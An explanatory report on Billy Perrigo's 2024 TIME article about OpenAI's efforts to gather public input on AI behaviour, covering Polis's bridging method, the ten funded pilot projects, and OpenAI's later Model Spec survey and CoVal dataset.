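# Billy Perrigo's 2024 TIME report on OpenAI's experiments with public input

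## What the TIME article reported

*Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, by the journalist Billy Perrigo, was published in TIME on 5 February 2024. It describes attempts by OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, to let members of the public help decide how its AI systems behave. OpenAI paid for ten outside experiments of this kind in 2023, and in January 2024 it formed a small team of its own to continue the work. Perrigo described how this came about and questioned whether a company in a commercial race would carry out what the public decided.

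A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. That training alone does not settle whether the model should offer legal advice, how it should compare political parties on climate policy, or when it should send a distressed user to a human therapist, so people have to make such decisions. Researchers call the work of making a system act on the values or intentions people want it to have "alignment", and Perrigo divided the problem in two. Computer scientists at OpenAI were working out how to align a model with human values at all, while colleagues in strategy and policy were asking whose values those should be and who should decide. Teddy Lee, an OpenAI product manager, read that passage aloud in *Collective Alignment*, a recorded OpenAI talk from April 2024, and thought it put the matter succinctly.

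Besides TIME's own page, the sources for the article's contents are a reprint of its opening paragraphs, an abstract in the EBSCO research database, the passage Lee read out, and a newsletter in which Perrigo introduced the piece.

### The interview behind the article

The story grew out of a quotation left over from an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Perrigo and a TIME colleague, Naina Bajekal, interviewed him in early November 2023 for a profile marking his selection as the magazine's CEO of the Year. *CEO of the Year 2023* (Bajekal, 2023), which Perrigo co-wrote, mentions an interview two days after OpenAI's first developer conference, so the date was probably 8 November. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November and took him back within five days. The two reporters had already filed a draft and had to discard much of it.

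Perrigo (2024) kept thinking about a remark of Altman's that had been left out of the profile, and printed it in the newsletter, under the same title as the article. "We have a new ability to do mass-scale direct democracy," Altman had told his interviewers, explaining that AI could talk with everybody and find out what they actually prefer. They were discussing how OpenAI should choose the rules for its systems, but Perrigo thought the remark had much larger implications. It led him to ask what powerful AI would do to democracy, and what democratic methods could do to make AI beneficial. OpenAI had been exploring the second question for most of a year.

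### Megill's complaint about voting

The article opens at OpenAI's headquarters in early May 2023, where Colin Megill is meeting seven staff members. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wants his help. Megill co-founded Polis, a nonprofit, open-source platform for public deliberation, and had worked on it for more than a decade with little public notice. According to the article's abstract, he was advising OpenAI on how such tools could help the public reach consensus on rules for AI.

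TIME reported that Megill believed democracy had hardly changed in hundreds of years, while the world had changed beyond recognition. In this view, a voter has to compress many beliefs into one vote every few years. Most of that variety is lost, so governments often fail to reflect what people want, and politics drifts toward polarization.

Arithmetic supports the first part of this. A ballot with four candidates records one of four answers, while asking a voter to agree, disagree or pass on ten statements allows 59,049 possible sets of answers. The extra detail can reveal which beliefs go together and where people who vote for opposing parties agree. Megill also claims that losing this detail pushes societies toward polarization, but arithmetic can't establish that causal claim. Elections also remove people from office, which a rich survey does not do.

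### How Polis works

An organizer asks a crowd an open question. Participants answer in short statements, which the platform shows to other participants one at a time. Each person votes agree, disagree or pass. The platform has no reply button, so someone who objects to a statement can only write another one for everyone else to vote on.

The software keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the few directions along which the data vary most. People who voted alike appear close together on the map, and a clustering algorithm divides them into a handful of groups. The groups are based only on votes, so participants don't have to state their party, age or religion.

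With the groups in place, Polis can pick out the statements that set one group apart from the rest, and also those that find favor in every group. For the cross-group ranking it estimates, group by group, how likely a member is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

$A_g$ is the number of agree votes in group $g$, and $V_g$ is the total number of votes the group cast on the statement, including passes. The added 1 and 2 keep the result from being too extreme when a group has cast few votes. A group that has not voted on a statement counts as one half, and a single agree vote raises that to two thirds, whereas a plain percentage would be 100.

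Suppose a conversation has produced one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everyone has voted on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 77% | 91/102 × 3/22 ≈ 0.12 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

A would come first in a count of total votes, but Polis ranks B first by a wide margin because 70% of each group supports it, while almost none of the 20 support A. Ranking statements by their support across opposed groups is called bridging.

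The formula gives the group of 20 as much weight as the group of 100, so a statement with unanimous support in the large group and none in the small one would score only about 0.05. This protects a minority from a majority that can outvote it every time, but it also gives a small bloc something close to a veto. The formula treats a long-standing minority the same as a bloc that recently organized to defeat a proposal. Scores also shrink as the number of groups grows. Support of 70% in each of two groups gives roughly 0.49, and in each of four groups roughly 0.24, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same conversation.

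In the OpenAI talk, Lee described a different safeguard, an idea from one of the grant teams. It sorts people by age, gender or geography and requires a minimum level of support in every category before a policy is adopted. If the two groups in the example were age groups and the minimum were one half, A would fail and B would pass, as before. The two approaches differ when a dispute cuts across demographic lines. If every age group is evenly divided on a question, a breakdown by age shows no difference between young and old, but Polis would probably find the two camps.

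TIME described Polis as a tool for public deliberations. In a stricter sense, deliberation is discussion in which people hear one another's reasons and may change their minds before deciding, and Polis offers only part of that. Participants read one another's statements, which may include reasons, but they vote alone and don't have to answer objections.

### From the grants to a team

OpenAI opened its grant program, Democratic Inputs to AI, in the same month as Megill's visit. The program drew nearly 1,000 applicants and gave ten teams $100,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). In its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI*, OpenAI described truly democratic processes as a high bar, invited "best-effort, democratic-in-spirit processes" as stepping stones, and presented the work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for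 it.

An internal team, Collective Alignment, followed in January 2024. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* named its two members as Tyna Eloundou, a researcher on the social effects of technology, and Lee.

The abstract of Perrigo's article mentions a wish to avoid the pitfalls that social media companies had met. Those companies had written rules for the speech of billions of people, largely behind closed doors, and the results had angered opposing political camps. Lee argued in a talk that no single small group can be trusted to make the best choices for the rest of humanity. Lee added that giving the public a say in the rules would make people more willing to trust and use the models, and that models that behaved as the public wanted would be less likely to provoke lawmakers into severe measures. Lee also said openly that a model suited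 to local tastes would win more paying customers. ChatGPT told decent bedtime stories for American children, for example, but parents elsewhere might want more about respect for elders.

Lee also warned that people often mean different things by "democratizing" AI, and borrowed a scheme that separates four meanings: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it, which the scheme calls governance. OpenAI's free version of ChatGPT widens use, and the interface it sells to programmers widens participation in development. An employee who works on either can sincerely believe that the company is democratizing AI, while an outsider who is thinking of governance believes it is not. Lee considered governance the most fundamental of the four, because whoever holds it can decide to end the free version.

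### Advice or decision

The article's doubt is about governance. According to the abstract, competitive pressure in the industry makes it uncertain whether OpenAI would have to carry out what the public decided or could treat it as advice. In the newsletter, Perrigo wrote of "powerful monetary forces" and asked what would happen if, or perhaps when, the incentives of capital ran against the will of the people. He concluded that the picture was not clear.

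On some questions, the public's wishes and OpenAI's commercial interests need not conflict. If people in one country want different bedtime stories, OpenAI gains by supplying them. It is harder when the public asks for something that costs the company money. Lee, perhaps without meaning to, gave an example in which experts might want a chatbot to help as much as possible with mental health because therapists are scarce, while the public might say that people should not rely on chatbots for this. A company that followed the public's answer would turn away users whom a rival would keep. If the decision is only advisory, the company can disregard it and keep those users.

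Altman had once described a stronger form of public input. The New Atlantis recalled that in 2016 he told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board for AI. In May 2023, he instead proposed to a US Senate committee an "alignment data set" that society and governments as a whole would create. That November, he proposed having AI chat with everybody.

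The three remarks were made to different audiences and do not prove a change of plan, but they describe quite different arrangements. An elected board can overrule a chief executive if it has the authority. From a data set or a large number of interviews, a chief executive can learn what people want, but is not bound to any next step. Direct democracy ordinarily means that citizens vote on a measure and the result takes effect. The process Altman described to TIME is closer to an opinion poll of unusual size and depth, and it leaves out who would combine people's preferences when they clash. It also treats those preferences as already formed, whereas deliberation is based on the idea that people may want something else once they have heard the other side. Altman has kept returning to the broader theme. In August 2026 he worried that a few powerful companies would control AI, as reported in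 TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

Days after the November interview, events at OpenAI provided a rough test of how much power formal authority gives a board. That June, Altman had told a conference that no one person should be trusted with the company, and had cited a safeguard, saying, "The board can fire me." Bajekal recounted that the board did fire him, and that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signaled in a letter that they would quit unless he returned. Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to make millions from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman came back, and only one of the six directors kept a seat.

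The directors were partly responsible for that defeat, because they never gave examples of the conduct they objected to. Staff might also have been more loyal to a rule that thousands of people had agreed on in public. But the directors lost within a week even though they had legal power over the company, which participants in a Polis conversation don't have.

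## What the ten funded pilot projects found

OpenAI announced its grant program on 25 May 2023, a few weeks after Megill's visit. The winning teams learned of their selection in mid-July and had to publish a report by 20 October, so each had about three months to design a process, build the software and try it on people. In the call for applications, OpenAI expected each team to involve at least 500 participants and required it to release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI's nonprofit funded the grants.

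OpenAI limited the call to questions about how a model behaves, such as under what conditions an AI assistant may give medical, legal or financial advice, whether it should offer emotional support, and how varied the people should be when someone asks for pictures of "a CEO." It chose this limit because it could test an answer by comparing a modified model with the ordinary one. It acknowledged that the public might also want a say in the economic effects of AI or the distribution of its benefits. OpenAI also stated in the call that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, but none of the sample questions was about deployment.

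OpenAI defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome" by transparent means. The experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions," so OpenAI would decide what to do with any text the participants agreed on. The company also said that the specific answers mattered less than progress in the methods.

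Such a clause is reasonable, since hardly anyone would want an untested three-month prototype to set the rules for ChatGPT. But the call also asked applicants to guard against participation washing, using a show of public involvement to gain legitimacy without giving up any power. A sponsor that may ignore the results can be accused of this however well the teams do their work.

The applications came from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked ten teams, with members from 12 countries. OpenAI (2023) listed the teams in a public code repository.

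| Project | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Judged how an AI should respond in particular scenarios |
| Collective Dialogues | Answered open questions, voted on one another's answers, and voted on rules drafted from them |
| Deliberation at Scale | Talked in small groups on video calls with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Told a chatbot what mattered to them and compared the resulting values |
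| Aligned | Helped to develop guidelines on a live platform that looks for agreement across opposed groups |
| Generative Social Choice | Gave opinions in their own words, which software condensed into a short list |
| Inclusive.AI | Spread voting tokens over statements, in a design meant for underserved groups |
| Rappler's Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Joined focus groups with a human or an AI moderator |
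| Ubuntu-AI | Supplied data about African creative work in return for payment |
| vTaiwan and Chatham House | Voted on statements in Polis and met face to face |

### Collective Dialogues

One team started with open questions and produced finished guidelines for how an AI assistant should handle three topics: medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*). Konya co-founded Remesh, the online discussion platform they used, so the team was partly testing its own tools.

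For each run, the team recruited 250 or 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read an introduction to the issue and answered open-ended questions, such as what an AI should do when there is no medical consensus on a vaccine. Then they voted on some of the other participants' answers. Reading hundreds of answers would take too long, so software predicted how each person would have voted on the rest. The percentages used in the next step are therefore partly estimates.

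To find common ground, the team scored each answer by its support in whichever demographic group liked it least:

$$b_i = \min(a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \ldots, a_{iN})$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of group $j$ that agrees with answer $i$. The team defined its groups by traits such as age, gender, religion, race and political party, whereas Polis forms groups from participants' votes. Both methods are forms of bridging, but under the team's method, the group that agrees least with an answer determines its score, whatever the group's size.

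Konya and colleagues saw the drawback and worked out a more general formula, in which $s_j$ is group $j$'s share of the population:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i - a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i - a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}}$$

Suppose an answer has 80% support in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and 30% in the remaining tenth. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives ordinary overall support, 75%. Lowering $\beta$ to one half makes the large group count three times as much as the small one instead of nine times, and the result falls to 67.5%. As $\alpha$ grows, the least favorable group counts for more, and the result approaches 30%. The same votes can look like broad consensus or like failure depending on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the team considered the right choice of measure an open question.

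GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, turned the best-scoring answers into draft clauses. For each clause, the software found the participant's answer that best supported it, estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how far the answer implied the clause, and multiplied that estimate by the answer's bridging score. One clause about linking to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This lets a reviewer trace each machine-written clause back to a participant's answer. The facilitators then chose 7 to 15 clauses from the 30 or 40 that GPT-4 typically produced.

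The team then consulted experts, recruited mostly through the facilitators' personal contacts. Doctors who read the medical draft noticed that it didn't define a "trusted source", and suggested a ranking with medical society guidelines at the top and individual opinion at the bottom. The team added the ranking, then changed the draft again after another 250 or 300 people commented on it. Finally, 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the guidelines as a whole. The ranking won 64% support, the second-lowest figure in the medical set, so following the experts' advice may have made the guidelines slightly less popular.

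| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cost of recruiting them | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Democrats | 78% | 85% | 87% |
| Independents | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Republicans | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Lowest support in any demographic group | 70% | 75% | 72% |

Each run took about two weeks. A citizens' assembly, in which a smaller panel studies and deliberates on an issue, can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. However, the figures in the table exclude the labor of the team and its experts.

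In its January 2024 summary, OpenAI reported that every guideline from the project had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. The lowest party figures round to 72%, and they measure support for each set of guidelines as a whole. Support for individual clauses among the general public ranged from 63% to 95%.

The vaccine run was the team's hardest test. At an OpenAI Demo Day in September 2023, the team had admitted that the agreement it first found between parties might only mean it had picked an uncontentious issue. With vaccines, the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened from 4 points to 15, but support held up in both parties.

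Part of that agreement comes from the design. The process discards divisive answers before anyone drafts a clause, so the clauses in the final vote draw on answers that have already passed one test of consensus. A vaccine clause instructing the AI to suggest seeing a medical professional got 94% support, while one on what to do when there is no medical consensus got 64%. The vote by 1,000 people does confirm that the agreement extends beyond the few hundred who produced it. But Konya and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not directly resolve questions on which people disagree and someone must still decide.

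The sample also inflated support for the medical guidelines, because participants were more enthusiastic about AI than the public. Among those who voted on the guidelines, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI and 26% were more concerned than excited. In a national survey by the Pew Research Center, the figures were 10% and 52%. Support for the guidelines was 87% among the excited participants but only 54% among the concerned ones. Reweighting the answers to Pew's proportions lowers overall support from 75% to about 66%, which is still a clear majority.

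### Values, cases and positions

Some of the other teams doubted that Collective Dialogues was right to gather opinions about rules. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) pointed to an earlier Polis exercise in which people had endorsed the statement that AI "should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can agree with that, and a model can learn almost nothing from it. Konya's clauses are far more specific, but the complaint applies to any method that rewards broad agreement, because vague statements win agreement easily.

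Their own project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, collected participants' values. A chatbot showed each participant a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked how ChatGPT should respond, and then why. Someone who wants the girl to talk to a religious leader, for example, may care that she has wise mentors. The chatbot wrote up the value as a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of what a person with that value pays attention to when choosing.

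Participants then compared cards by reading a short machine-written story about a person who had moved from one value to another, for instance from disciplining a child to sparking the child's curiosity, and saying whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the team linked the two cards, and it called the network of links a moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues counted a new value as wiser only if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the old one in that situation.

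The team tried this on 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive requests, and about 89% felt well represented. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 grant report on the project, reports that 71 possible links had enough votes to judge, and that the team dropped only two because people disagreed about which value was wiser. Such agreement is striking on a subject like abortion, but it may partly reflect the stories, which present the change of values as a realization and so invite the reader to approve of it.

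Case Law for AI Policy, a University of Washington project, collected judgments on specific situations. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asked what legal strategy to adopt. The team prepared five kinds of response, including a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds were acceptable and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it mattered whether children played its games and which states it operated in. GPT-4 then wrote many variations of the case by changing these details.

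This approach is attractive because people may agree about a case when they can't agree about a principle, much as judges do in common law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper about legal reasoning and AI, is one later sign of interest in the approach, and its author has since begun working with the team. But in the 2023 pilot, the experts did most of the judging. Members of the public were supposed to rate the responses for appropriateness and harm, and the University of Washington project page still listed the results of that stage as forthcoming.

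*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) collected free-text opinions from 100 Americans on how far a chatbot should adapt itself to its user, and reduced them to five statements meant to represent the group. The software looks for a statement that 20 of the 100 would rate highly, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. A view shared by a fifth of the participants can therefore get its own statement without the support of the whole group.

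The researchers proved that this procedure is fair in a specific sense. If any 20 people would all give the same statement at least a certain rating, whether or not that statement is on the list, at least one of them must get a statement from the list that he or she rates at least that highly. The proof assumes that the language model always predicts ratings correctly and finds the best possible statement. GPT-4 did neither perfectly, so the researchers checked the list with 100 new people, and 93 said that one of the five statements captured their opinion mostly or perfectly.

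Four of the five statements were about privacy and control over one's data, and the fifth was about truthfulness. OpenAI could have followed all five at once. Contradictory positions are harder to use because someone still has to choose among them. The pilot's two surveys reached 200 people, well short of the 500 in OpenAI's call.

### The lessons OpenAI drew

OpenAI's January summary admitted several difficulties, including that many teams had found public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should capture people's more settled values and also run often enough to detect real changes. The summary gave no figures for how much opinion changed, and some of the change may come from people answering a question they had never thought about before. That would be a reason for more deliberation, since asking more often would not help much. Participants seemed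 comfortable with rules that change. A clause calling for regular updates appeared in all three sets of Collective Dialogues guidelines and won 85% support on average.

Other teams besides Konya's also had recruitment problems. OpenAI reported that some teams' online recruits tended to view AI favorably and that most teams had serious trouble reaching people with little internet access.

Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, ran 15 consultations, some with a human moderator and some with ChatGPT playing a moderator called Rai. Speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper performed poorly on Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Rappler found transcription errors that significantly changed what participants had meant, so some people took part without having their views accurately recorded. More participants found the human-led sessions engaging and trustworthy than the AI-led ones.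 This is a drawback of using AI moderators, the cheapest way to run such consultations worldwide.

The last difficulty was that majorities could override small groups with strong feelings. Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them each time. Seeking agreement across demographic groups does little to protect such a minority if its members are spread across all of those groups.

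Inclusive.AI tried another remedy, quadratic voting, in which the number of votes equals the square root of the tokens a person spends. Four tokens give a person two votes on one statement, or one vote on each of four statements. People can put more weight on a point they care about, but each extra vote takes more tokens than the last. Nine tokens give a person three votes on a question, so a group whose members each spend nine can outvote a group twice its size whose members each spend one, but not a group ten times its size. OpenAI reported that participants considered methods of this kind, which reflect how strongly people feel, more democratic and fair.

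### From an accepted process to a changed model

The pilots are good evidence that public input processes can run quickly and that participants mostly accept them. In Collective Dialogues, 75% said they trusted the process and 79% believed the team would use their contributions appropriately. The second question was about writing the guidelines, and nobody asked participants whether they expected OpenAI to adopt them.

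People may also be easier to please when nothing depends on the result. The Meaning Alignment Institute noted that its participants had never used a model trained on their moral graph, and it expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences some of them disliked. The recruits were paid volunteers with little reason to cheat. If their votes could change ChatGPT for everyone, companies and political campaigns would have a reason to organize. Rappler warned from experience that disinformation networks had already manipulated opinion online. Klingefjord and colleagues left protection against malicious groups to later work.

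These teams also left training a model to later work. Feng and colleagues had yet to test whether a model could apply their cases to new requests, and Konya and colleagues thought their guidelines might need tighter wording before anyone could implement them. OpenAI had limited the grants to model behavior so that it could compare a modified model with the ordinary one, but none of these teams reported such a comparison in 2023.

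The teams could not find out by themselves whether a company would follow their results. Aviv Ovadya, who advised the program and co-wrote the Collective Dialogues paper, had the teams describe their methods on standard "process cards" so that an AI company could see where each might fit into its decisions. At the Demo Day, he said that a list of the points in a company's decision-making where these methods could be used would be invaluable. Only the company can supply that list. In January 2024, OpenAI promised to create a system for building public input into its models and to run further pilots with the teams' prototypes, but it did not name a decision that the public would make.

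## What OpenAI's later surveys found and changed

The Collective Alignment team began with two tasks OpenAI had set in January 2024, which were to build a system to feed public input into its models and to put the grant teams' prototypes to use. In the OpenAI talk that April, Lee said the team was asking colleagues in other departments where outside views would help them make decisions. Lee also said the team wanted to hear from people who don't use ChatGPT as well as those who do.

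Work on the first task produced a study in August 2025 and a dataset in January 2026. The second task is harder to trace. Neither publication describes using a grant team's prototype. Participants each ranked a chatbot's answers and explained their choices, without talking to one another or voting on one another's statements. This process resembles the paid rating work that AI companies routinely use to train models.

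### The Model Spec

OpenAI compared the public's views with its Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024, three months after Perrigo's article.

Each rule in the document has a level of authority. The rules at the top, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, cannot be overridden by any user or outside developer. Defaults are lower down and apply when neither the user nor a developer has told the model otherwise. By default, the assistant should not insult people, but it can write a roast if a user asks for one. Defaults still matter a lot because they apply in every conversation where nobody changes them.

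OpenAI first credited public input with changes to the Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people and reports that early insights had "directly informed some modifications." OpenAI did not identify the modifications, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It disclosed much more about the study that followed.

### The August 2025 study

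OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their native languages.

OpenAI asked each participant to review 5 to 20 prompts rather than read the Model Spec. It chose prompts to which people might reasonably want different answers. Each prompt came with four possible answers. A model had written three of them to reflect different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had written the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer. They could also add their own criteria.

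OpenAI then used a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, to rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. It called this tool the Model Spec Ranker. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

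The 80% figure depends on the ranker as well as OpenAI's rules, so it may overstate how well the rules match participants' preferences. Many of the rules are loose enough to support several rankings, and OpenAI acknowledged that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted them. GPT-5 may have agreed with the participants partly because it had already learned what people tend to like, regardless of what the Model Spec says. Running the ranker without the document, or with a deliberately altered one, would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI did not report such a test.

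A company that chooses the prompts also decides what participants can disagree about. These prompts concerned the tone and content of individual answers, so participants could not object to, for example, the release of a model or the collection of user data.

### From a disagreement to a proposed rule

A ranking doesn't show how to rewrite a rule. If most people rank a blunt answer above a cautious one, they may dislike the caution itself or only the way the model expressed it. OpenAI tried two ways of using disagreements between the participants and the ranker to reword the rules, and focused on the largest disagreements.

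The first was fully automated. A reasoning model looked through the rankings and explanations for patterns of disagreement and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then re-ranked the answers under the changed text, and the system kept the proposals that brought the new rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI tried giving the model large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and one conversation at a time, which let it consider subtler issues. Both versions produced largely the same proposals.

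On the second route, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then judged whether each of the participants' written explanations supported the intent of each change, opposed it or was unrelated to it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated system missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a person cannot read the explanations of a million participants. The automated system judges a proposal by whether the ranker agrees more with the public afterwards, so a quirk in how the ranker reads a rule can make a poor rule look like an improvement. OpenAI warned that the results could change with the underlying model.

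Under either route, OpenAI never showed participants the proposed rules to ask whether they matched what the participants had meant. It listed this omission among the study's limitations. In the Collective Dialogues pilot, by contrast, 1,000 people had voted on the finished clauses.

### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something the existing principles already supported, from changes of principle, where they wanted something the principles ruled out. It said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its order of authority. Reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that did not appear in the data.

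OpenAI staff made the final decisions, without a public vote. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both describe one proposal that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The first is a consultancy's summary of the study, and the second is a news item.

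| Proposal | Decision and reason | Model Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable on any topic | Adopted as a clarification | Contains the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Declined because of the risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale | Still forbids it |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work on safeguards | Still restricts it |

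The change OpenAI adopted is small. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a named politician, if it did not exploit the characteristics of a specific person or group. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its topic or subject. The word "general" could have referred to the topic or the audience, and the new wording makes clear that the rule concerns the audience. Both versions allow a speech in favor of one candidate.

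An example in the same section helps explain why OpenAI declined the political proposal. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should offer relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate, but it should not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

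Someone comparing answers to that one request could easily prefer the most personal reply because it looks the most helpful. The danger becomes clear only when one imagines a campaign sending the same request for millions of voters, so OpenAI was right to hesitate before turning this preference into a rule. But the study's design kept participants from considering that danger. They might have changed their minds if they had heard the objection and discussed it, and OpenAI concluded that consequential changes needed more deliberation and expert input.

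The decision on erotica is different because OpenAI did not object to what the participants wanted. In the February version, OpenAI had already mentioned that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the first release, and that it was exploring one. The October version repeats this almost word for word. Between the two versions, OpenAI moved the rule from the highest level of authority to the next, where the company can vary a rule by product or the user's age. This makes an adult mode easier to introduce, though OpenAI did not attribute the move to the survey.

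OpenAI probably adopted more changes than the one in the table. It had promised to include the adopted changes in its next release, and its *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025, sixteen days after the study came out, credit "several other improvements" to public input from a collective alignment process. Two additions between the February and October versions fit the study's findings closely. Under the October text, the assistant should respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, such as a remark that everyone would be better off without the user. In another added example, the assistant should write a paragraph criticizing conversion therapy as harmful and unscientific, and a refusal counts as a violation.

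Either addition could have come from the participants, but OpenAI did not credit them. The company was revising its mental health guidance at the time for other reasons, and consulted experts on a related update to GPT-5 that October.

Models also have to follow the new wording. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against published rules of conduct. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average adherence score of 79%, with lower marks for avoiding political manipulation, the subject of the rule that the survey helped reword. OpenAI has since replaced that model in ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI reported broad improvement across its newer models but acknowledged that they still did not fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind a revision.

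### CoVal

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the material from the same 1,000 participants. The OpenAI team wanted to know why people preferred certain answers, which a ranking doesn't record. It used the criteria that participants had rated and written to build a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer.

Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to +10, where a negative number meant that an answer should avoid the thing described. They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After the researchers removed unusable entries such as "I like this", 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

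The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core reduces each list to at most four highly rated criteria that the researchers judged compatible. Its list for the Senegal question omits both of those criteria. Under that list, the model should use a neutral tone and simple analogies, give documented advantages and mention gender equality.

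To score an answer with CoVal-full, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They add up these weights for the criteria that the answer meets, and divide by the highest total an answer could achieve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}}{\sum_{i:\, \bar{r}_i > 0} \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}}$$

$M$ is the set of criteria that the answer meets, $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. Suppose that 16 people rate one criterion +8 on average, and one person writes a second criterion and rates it +9. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the first has a weight of 8 × 2 = 16 and the second has a weight of 9. An answer that meets only the first scores 16/25 = 0.64. If it also does something that 16 people rated −5, it loses 10 points and falls to 6/25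 = 0.24.

The fourth root gives lone writers a lot of influence. If weight rose in proportion to the number of raters, the first answer would score 128/137, or about 0.93. The average prompt has 15.4 criteria, and probably more than half come from single writers. Six criteria that 16 people rated +5 would together weigh 60, while nine that only their own writers rated, each at +9, would weigh 81. This protects unusual opinions, but a CoVal-full score can depend heavily on ideas that only one person has endorsed. CoVal-core uses a simpler rule, and an answer that meets three of the four criteria scores 0.75.

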